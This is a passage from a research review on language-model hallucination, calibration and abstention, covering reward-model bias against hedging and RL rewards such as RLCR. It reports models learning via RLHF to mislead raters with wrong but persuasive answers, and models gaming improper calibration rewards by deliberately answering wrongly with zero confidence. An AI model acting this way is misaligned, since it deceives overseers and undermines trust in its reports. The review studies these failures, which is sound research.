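*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model's wrong answers consist of, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured how many there were. If a model can't connect an unfamiliar question with its answer during training, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions. Its loss is then lowest if it gives each possible answer a probability equal to that answer's frequency among those examples. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and hypothesise that the model will repeat it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

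They tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open base model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the first copy's training set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's set, half of them were B and half were C. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. On familiar test questions, both copies favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, while the second copy's moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever letter was right.

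A second experiment used trivia questions with short written answers and three versions of the training set:

- Every question came with its true answer.
- The unfamiliar questions came with "I don't know" and the others with the true answer.
- The same number of questions came with "I don't know", but without regard to how familiar they were.

As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more false answers and the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So to learn when to abstain, a model has to be trained on abstentions paired with questions that it can't answer itself, whatever the number of abstentions in the training data.

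Kang and colleagues also compared two reward schemes that differed only in the reward for abstaining. In both, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model defaulted to random guesses on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstaining when that scored 0. On a question with four options, a blind guess loses 1.75 points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second.

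This is good evidence that training sets the default, because the copies differed only in how the examples were labelled or rewarded. But the evidence comes from one small model that learned one narrow task at a time. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account applies to completely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are about things a model has partly learned.

### Calibration before and after post-training

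Neither group compared the model's confidence with its accuracy across the stages of training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plots how often the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were right against the probabilities it gave them, before and after post-training. The base model's curve runs close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's curve departs from it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had already found that a preference-trained model was badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem.

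Temperature is a number that a program divides the model's scores by before turning them into probabilities. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to 0.76 and 0.24 but keeps the answers in the same order. If one temperature repairs calibration on many questions, training has exaggerated the differences between answers but preserved the information about which ones are reliable. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites both reports as evidence that preference training makes models overconfident, perhaps by exaggerating these differences.

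Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached a different conclusion. They tested LLaMA-7B before post-training, after imitation training and after preference training, and found that imitation training worsened calibration while preference training had little further effect. They measured the expected calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

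Imitation harmed calibration more with some sets of examples than with others. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, raised the error most. An equally large set written by volunteers did less harm, and on MMLU it improved calibration after the first pass before making it worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's examples are too alike, though they call this largely an intuition. In almost every run, calibration worsened with each further pass through the data, as one would expect if the model was overfitting a small training set.

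The studies' results differ partly because they compare different things. GPT-4's two curves show the model before and after all of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of imitation from that of preference feedback. Zhu and colleagues did separate them, but their preference stage was mild. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The same study found that LoRA prevented most of the damage from imitation training, so it may also have limited the effect of preference training. The preference stage also started from a model that three passes through Alpaca had already left miscalibrated, and it used rankings from GPT-4, not from people.

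The studies also measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token: the next word of a text, the first token of a name or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Nakkiran and colleagues, whose results point to preference training instead, measured confidence in the meaning of whole answers. A model can become overconfident on one measure but not the other.

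Xie and colleagues used imitation to repair an overconfident model, so imitation doesn't always harm calibration. The harm Zhu and colleagues measured probably comes more from repeated passes through narrow data than from imitation itself.

### What raters prefer

If preference training makes models sound too sure, the simplest explanation is that raters like answers that sound sure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by generating answers with different degrees of assertiveness. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement of the number of errors in an answer. This distortion matters more for truthfulness than the preference does, because asking raters to look out for mistakes doesn't remove it.

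In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four existing preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of uncertainty, such as "I think" or "perhaps". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, so a text containing one had about a 53% chance of being the rejected half of its pair. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

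Raters didn't favour emphatic certainty either. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, 2.95% against 2.72%, and raters chose plain texts over emphatic ones 9% more often. This partly contradicts the idea that people reward confidence, though a plain statement already sounds confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people decided whether to rely on a program's answer to a difficult trivia question after seeing only the answer's opening words. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings. When the opening was hedged, they looked up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

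The counts from the datasets don't hold accuracy constant. Hedged answers may have been worse on average, in which case the raters were right to reject more of them. Even a small difference in quality could explain a 53 to 47 split. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* has the stronger design because its researchers controlled assertiveness themselves.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model's accuracy rose, but human raters' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so raters found its arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. The researchers conclude that the imperfect reward used in ordinary preference training had taught the models trained on it to persuade raters even when their answers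 were wrong.

Instructions to value humility can reverse the preference, as they seem to have done with InstructGPT's labellers.

### How reward models score a hedge

Raters' judgements affect a model mostly through the reward model trained on them, whose bias may be larger or smaller than theirs. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model trained on the four datasets they had searched. They had it score different openings to answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 5.89, the difference between the plain and hedged averages, means a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

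The reward model ranks the three kinds of wording much as the raters did, but its penalty for hedging looks far larger than theirs. The two penalties aren't directly comparable, because the datasets contain long answers of varying quality, while the test used fragments that differed only in their wording. A reward model may also give odd scores to unfinished sentences.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used complete answers and newer reward models. They tested five models, including the top model in a public ranking and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers. They argued that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged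 wrong ones. Their accuracy in ranking the right answer above the wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Only the wording changed, so differences in quality can't explain the result.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. For each model, they computed the average difference in internal activity between hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the final score. Afterwards, each of the five models tended to score the direct version higher when it had identified the right answer and the hedged version higher when it had not. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The models evidently had some information about which answers were correct, but their bias against hedging had outweighed it.

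The same method worked less reliably for stated levels of confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and checked whether the level the reward model scored highest matched its success on the question. Before correction, the correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. At full strength, the correction raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose preference for "high" had carried useful information.

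In 2024, Leng and colleagues found that two reward models favoured answers with high confidence scores. They took pairs of answers to the same prompts, one preferred and one rejected, and appended a random confidence score out of 10. Both models consistently rated the same answer higher when its confidence score was 7 to 10 than when it was 0 to 3, even when raters had rejected the answer. One of the two was a DPO model, which can serve as its own reward model.

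The claim that this bias comes from the raters is mostly an inference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several other superficial preferences of reward models to patterns in their training data, and shows that further training on pairs designed to break those patterns reduces the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%. It is reasonable to expect the same of the bias against hedging. But the bias could also come from pretraining, because a reward model starts as a language model, which has read a lot of text in which the better answer is the more assured one.

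### From the reward model to the trained model

The models that people use show the expected pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the base and imitation-trained versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the preference-trained version expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 changed in the same direction, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of imitation training from those of preference training. Outsiders don't know everything that OpenAI changed between versions, so the GPT-3 comparison alone can't show that the reward model was responsible.

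Leng and colleagues tested this link by training models. They started from an imitation-trained version of Llama 3 8B and, in the first run, applied ordinary preference training. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could influence the result. The third run used the same prompts as the second, but the researchers first corrected the reward model by training it to reward high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, for answers without step-by-step reasoning.

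| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average stated confidence | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.58 |
| With confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | Nearly 100% | 0.51 |
| With confidence requests and a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.56 |

The average stated confidence is accuracy plus calibration error. This sum is exact if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and an upper limit otherwise. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

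In Leng and colleagues' own figures for this model, ordinary preference training reduced the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons with the imitation-trained model, although they write that such training worsens calibration. The comparisons covered six tests, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, the error fell because accuracy rose by almost five points while stated confidence was already very high and had little room to rise. With Mistral-7B and no step-by-step reasoning, the error mostly rose, but by less than 0.02.

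The effect was clearer when the reward model rated the confidence scores themselves. The language model then gave almost every answer a near-certain score, and its scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the reward model lowered the calibration error on all six tests of direct answers; on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.55 to 0.40. Both runs used the same language model, prompts and algorithm, so this is good evidence that a reward model's bias towards confidence passes to the model it trains.

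The correction did less to help the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their separation of 0.56 is still close to chance and below that of the imitation-trained model. A model can have a low calibration error if its confidence always equals its average accuracy. That confidence helps a user decide how far to trust the model in general, but not which answers to check.

A reward model can also encourage false statements because it lacks the information to judge them. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score biographies and plot summaries, using labels from an automatic fact-checker that gave 2 points for each true statement and subtracted 3 for each false one. One was trained on text by GPT-3.5, which included true statements that were unfamiliar to its base model, Llama 2 7B. It learned that unfamiliar statements can deserve high scores, and overrated them. The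 other was trained on text by Llama 2 7B itself, where unfamiliar statements were mostly false, so it gave them low scores.

Models trained with the second reward model made far fewer false statements and about as many true ones. In biographies, 64% of their statements were true, compared with 53% under the first reward model and 47% after imitation alone. In plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. A reward model trained on the judgements of well-informed raters could have the same weakness as the first one, because the raters would approve claims that the reward model cannot verify.

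Leng and colleagues attached the confidence scores at random, and Kang and colleagues used a fact-checker in place of people, so neither experiment starts from raters' own dislike of hedging. To test whether that dislike makes a language model hedge less, researchers would need people to judge pairs of hedged and direct answers of equal accuracy. They could then train one reward model on the raters' actual choices and another on the same choices with the preference for directness balanced out, and use each to train a copy of the same language model. Any difference in how often the copies hedge would come from the raters' preference for directness.

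## Experiments on reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In theory, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to find out whether this reward makes the models overconfident or stops them from abstaining. The groups have also tested rewards that take confidence or abstention into account.

### Stated confidence under the right-or-wrong reward

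Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions. Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question but left out one or both of the relevant ones two thirds of the time, so the model often lacked information it needed. During testing, the model also had to state its confidence, which the right-or-wrong reward had never scored.

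| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 72.9% | 0.39, 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 47.8%, 52.5% | 0.45, 0.49 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary training harms calibration. In their results, calibration error rose on unfamiliar kinds of question but fell on the kind used in training.

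The trained model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the error it would have if its stated confidence were always 100%. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Before training, its average stated confidence was at most 93%. Training therefore raised its confidence to 100%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed only because accuracy rose more. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

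Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found the same pattern in three models that they trained on mathematics. Calibration error fell on mathematics in all three, but on other tasks it rose from 0.49 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.34 to 0.48 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.44 to 0.53 in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The last two also became four to six points less accurate on those tasks.

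The result closest to "no harm" comes from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They sampled 16 answers to each question and computed confidence from how far the answers agreed in meaning, rather than asking the model for a percentage. Confidence is 1 if all 16 agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the average calibration error over four sets of questions went from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model.

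These small changes are only partly reassuring. The Qwen model's accuracy on the training task rose by less than two points, so the training had little effect overall. The Llama model learned much more, and its error fell on the training task but rose on all three of the others. That rise was still much smaller than most of those in stated confidence, so the reward seems to affect a model's stated confidence more than the spread of its answers.

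### Fewer admissions of not knowing

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured abstention directly. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and ended every prompt with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a key number removed.

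All four models refused less often after training, even though the prompt explicitly allowed refusals. On one set of 600 word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up refusing almost none. The models were not especially cautious before training, with average refusal rates between 0% and 20%, and training removed most of the refusals they did make.

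*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, because the context lacks a detail, the premise is false or nobody knows the answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. They did worse than those assistants even on mathematics, where they often invented the missing information.

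The 24% figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because the two models behind it, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill, learned by imitating reasoning written by other models. No right-or-wrong reward acted on them directly. Comparing copies of Tülu 3 from successive training stages is a better test. At two model sizes, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved on most kinds of question during imitation and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The exception was questions with missing context, where the sharpest drop came during imitation training.

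They also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one dataset it abstained less. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so the effect may not hold for every model.

### Adding questions without an answer

Song and colleagues restored abstention by replacing 10% of the training problems with altered versions that have no solution, and giving 1 point for "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the set of 600 word problems rose from 1% to 81%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4%, and learned to refuse only when 30% of the training problems were unsolvable.

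Refusals also spread to questions outside mathematics. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the time instead of 1%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored even higher. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can tell questions it can answer from those it can't.

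Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by up to five points, and by up to ten on a small set of competition problems. One reason is that the reward can favour refusing over attempting an answer. If 10% of problems are unsolvable and the model cannot tell which, always refusing earns 0.1 points on average. An attempt earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving a solvable problem, so refusing is better whenever that chance is below 11%. If 50% were unsolvable, refusing would always be at least as good. In practice the models could partly tell the problems apart, but with 50% unsolvable problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy still fell from about 55% to 45%.

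This method also leaves the incentive to guess in place for problems that have an answer. If a solvable problem is too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### Rewarding honest percentages

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also scores the model's stated confidence. They call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. After reasoning, the model gives an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

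$$R = z - (q - z)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier penalty.

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it receives a reward of 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, an average of 0.09. If it states a confidence of 1, the reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of −0.4. If it states a confidence of 0, the reward is 0 whether it is right or wrong.

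A model with probability $p$ of being right does best by stating $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, while one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

In its first tests, RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward, and its accuracy was 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, and accuracy was slightly higher. The error on unfamiliar tasks was also about half that of the untrained model, so RLCR improved calibration there. After training on mathematics, RLCR's error was 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.25 on other tasks,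 compared with 0.49.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the RLCR model from writing one, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

Briefly training the model before RLCR to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 gave the best calibration after mathematics training, but lowered accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Even without this step, RLCR models sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question.

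Stated confidence can also improve without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take a finished assistant and look at the point where it writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Their loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2 ,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to writing the number $i$. This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write, so training doesn't have to sample them. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, such as 67 for an answer that is right two times in three. Certainty about which number to write does no harm here, because the number itself expresses the uncertainty.

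Training on HotpotQA reduced the calibration error on that task from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. On four other question sets, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for the Llama model, from 0.38 to 0.21 for the Ministral model and from 0.31 to 0.25 for the Qwen model. The loss scores only the confidence in an answer the model has already given, so it provides no direct incentive to give a different answer.

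### When a wrong answer earns more

With reinforcement learning, the model's answer and its confidence both affect the reward, so a badly chosen penalty can favour an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that might be right. Suppose RLCR used the log loss instead of the Brier penalty. A right answer given with confidence $q$ would then earn $1 + \ln q$, and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would earn −0.31 on average. If it instead gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported a confidence close to zero, it would earn more, because its reward would be only slightly below zero.

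The log penalty causes this problem because it has no upper limit, so it can outweigh any fixed reward for a right answer, including the 1 point given here. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but even a bounded penalty can be too heavy, as the table shows for a doubled Brier penalty. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

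| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty counted twice | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving up is the better policy when the chance of success is below 50% under the doubled Brier penalty, or below about 65% under the log penalty.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to exploit such rewards. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed two paragraphs at random.

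| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions and less than half as many on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since honest attempts at hard questions receive the least reward. Some of the model's replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward scored only confidence, with no points for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

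Models don't always exploit an exploitable reward. On the original HotpotQA questions, the doubled Brier and log penalties lowered accuracy by no more than a point. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both penalties reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on problems the model could otherwise solve half the time. Tan and colleagues don't determine when exploitation occurs.

A theoretically safe reward does not guarantee good accuracy either. One reward in the study gives $c$ points for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose under this reward, but its accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% under the right-or-wrong reward. RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on the same problems. The formula determines only which behaviour earns the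 most, and training may not reach that behaviour.

### Scoring abstention separately

A model can also express uncertainty by abstaining instead of giving a percentage. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 0 points for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the training algorithm no longer scores them the same. During training, abstentions became more common in groups of attempts where they were the best reply, and less common in groups that also contained a right answer.

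Such a reward applies the same tolerance for risk whoever is asking. With 1 point for a right answer, the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this reason and trains a model to follow a confidence target in the prompt. It also notes that an earlier attempt to do this failed because the model behaved much the same whatever the target. This matters because Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics are useful only if a model can adjust to the threshold it is given.

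Researchers can also have the model state its confidence and then apply the threshold themselves. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its models this way, counting an answer with a confidence below 0.5 as an abstention.

Methods that score abstention and methods that score percentages turn out to be closely related. Testing a stated confidence against a randomly drawn threshold already favours honesty, and Tan and colleagues generalise this result. They prove that averaging the scores over all thresholds $t$, with any positive weighting, gives a reward that favours both honest confidence and the best available answer. If the weight is $2(1-t)$, which gives low thresholds more influence, a stated confidence of $c$ earns on average

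$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

for a right and a wrong answer. These are exactly RLCR's rewards. RLCR can therefore be seen as training for every risk threshold at once, whereas a three-way reward trains for only one.

### Rewarding agreement among right answers

Yu and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR often stated different confidence percentages for answers with the same meaning. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, drops the percentages and trains the model so that agreement among its sampled answers becomes a better sign of correctness.

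For each question, the model makes eight attempts. Let $a$ be the share of the other seven attempts that agree with a given one. The reward for that attempt is

$$z + \lambda\,[\,z a + (1-z)(1-a)\,] ,$$

so a right answer earns more if other attempts agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't. Suppose three attempts are right, three give the same wrong answer and two give other wrong answers. With $\lambda = 1$, each right attempt earns 1.29, each copy of the repeated wrong answer 0.71 and each of the other two 1.00. The average is exactly 1, so the update discourages the repeated mistake, which would otherwise look like confidence, and leaves the isolated ones alone.

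Over four sets of questions, the three models had average calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 after training with the right-or-wrong reward. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The researchers then computed confidence from the same samples in four other ways, and the result held in 23 of 24 comparisons. This makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to one measure.

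The agreement term cannot replace the reward for correctness. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%, because giving many different wrong answers scored well. The combined reward also has this weakness, as its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. If only one of the eight attempts is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, then at the end of training the right attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1.2, so the update favours the wrong answers. This may partly explain why the Llama model reached 27.0% on HotpotQA with the combined reward, compared with 30.8% under the right-or-wrong reward.

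To measure the model's confidence, a program has to sample 16 answers and compare every pair, which takes 120 comparisons per question if another language model judges them. A simple measure of word overlap worked nearly as well for calibration. With either method, the user can't tell from a single reply how uncertain the model is.

### Confidence in the reasoning

RLCR scores a model's confidence in its answer but not in the reasoning behind it. In October 2026, Lee and Lee published a method that scores both by subtracting a further penalty from RLCR's reward. The penalty is proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$ if the answer is right and to $c_r^2$ if it is wrong, where $c_a$ is the model's confidence in the answer and $c_r$ is its confidence in the reasoning. A model that gives a right answer therefore loses reward if it reports high confidence in the answer but low confidence in the reasoning.

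The additional penalty makes the reward slightly improper. If both parts have a weight of 1 and the model is right half of the time, its best policy is to state a confidence of 0.4 in the answer and 0.2 in the reasoning. For equal weights $\lambda$ in general, the best confidence in the answer is $p/(1 + \lambda p(1-p))$, which is below $p$ except when $p$ is 0 or 1. Making a deliberate mistake still never increases the expected reward. Since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, lowering their stated confidence could help even though it isn't strictly honest.

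On tasks unlike the training questions, the calibration error for the three models was 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28 under RLCR. Accuracy was also 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than under RLCR. However, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores on these tasks separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.54), the same as under RLCR.

Lee and Lee also tested the two parts of the penalty separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The part for wrong answers produced the whole improvement in calibration, reducing calibration error from 0.20 to 0.15. When this part is used alone, a model can avoid it entirely by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, so the formula doesn't guarantee better calibration. One possible explanation for the improvement is that learning to doubt its reasoning also makes the model less sure of its answers.

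### Comparing the remedies

The table compares each method with the right-or-wrong reward, except ConfTuner, which starts from a finished assistant. Its figures compare that assistant before and after ConfTuner training. Behavioral Calibration, which Lee and Lee included in their tests, also scores stated confidence. The errors for agreement-based training come from sampled answers and the others come from stated percentages, so they aren't directly comparable.

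| Method | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error on other tasks | Can giving up or answering wrongly earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% unanswerable problems | Up to 10 points lower | Not measured | Yes, on problems the model can rarely solve |
| RLCR | 0.2 to 7.4 points lower | 0.20–0.28, against 0.46–0.53 | No |
| Behavioral Calibration | 0.6 to 2.1 points lower | 0.22–0.31, against 0.48–0.50 | No, in theory |
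| Agreement among answers | 0.8 to 3.8 points lower | 0.11–0.14, against 0.16–0.24 | Yes, on hard questions late in training |
| Confidence in the reasoning | 0.3 to 2.8 points lower | 0.16–0.19, against 0.48–0.53 | No, with equal weights |
| ConfTuner | No reinforcement learning to compare | 0.13–0.25, against 0.23–0.38 | No direct incentive |

Tests by other groups are useful because results for RLCR vary widely. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one point, but Lee and Lee found a loss of 7.4 points on mathematics with the Llama model. Yu and colleagues also found a smaller improvement in calibration. In their tests, RLCR's stated confidence had an average error of 0.16 to 0.20 and was worse at separating right from wrong answers than agreement among the untrained model's samples. They think RLCR moves towards giving every answer a similar confidence, close to the model's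 average accuracy. Each of these groups was comparing RLCR with a method of its own, so a test by researchers without a competing method would be more convincing.

Over-abstention is mainly a risk for methods that reward "I don't know" directly. Models trained with RLCR and similar methods always give an answer, and a user or a program can decide afterwards whether the stated confidence is high enough. *CalibraRL* (2026), which concerns models that answer from retrieved documents, examined questions to which a model sometimes replied "I don't know". When the model did answer, it was usually wrong on many of these questions, but it was right more than half of the time on some and nearly always right on a few. A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for all of these questions, so *CalibraRL* makes the reward depend on how well the model does on the question when it answers.

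Scoring confidence without also rewarding correct answers can cause the same problem. Yu and colleagues tested Rewarding Doubt, which uses a capped log penalty on stated confidence and gives no points for a right answer. After training, the Mistral model declined to answer 34.5% of questions in HotpotQA and 27.6% in NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 41.9% to 19.3%. The Qwen model trained in the same way kept its accuracy, so this failure also depends on the model.

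All the calibration methods carried over to new tasks to some degree, but confidence and accuracy still commonly differed by about 20 percentage points on those tasks. RLCR has the strongest support so far for developers who want a stated percentage from a reasoning model, because its reward is safe in theory, Tan and colleagues found little loss of accuracy with it, and three groups besides its inventors have tested it. Adding confidence in the reasoning may improve it, but only the researchers who proposed this have reported results so far.

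### Use by large developers

Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers trained them on a narrow range of tasks. Large developers rarely publish their rewards, so outsiders usually can't tell whether they use RLCR, a three-way reward or something else.

Frequent abstention, as in OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, doesn't show how a model was rewarded either, because instructions alone can make a model abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often just by adding a system prompt (the text a model receives before a conversation) that described when not to answer.

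## Measurements of what a model internally registers about its own answers

A model can learn to abstain on the right questions only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Schulman's case for reinforcement learning assumes such a signal exists, and rewards for honest confidence depend on it too. Researchers have looked for it by asking models to judge their own answers, by reading their internal activity, and by altering that activity to see whether the answers change.

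### Asking a model about its own answers

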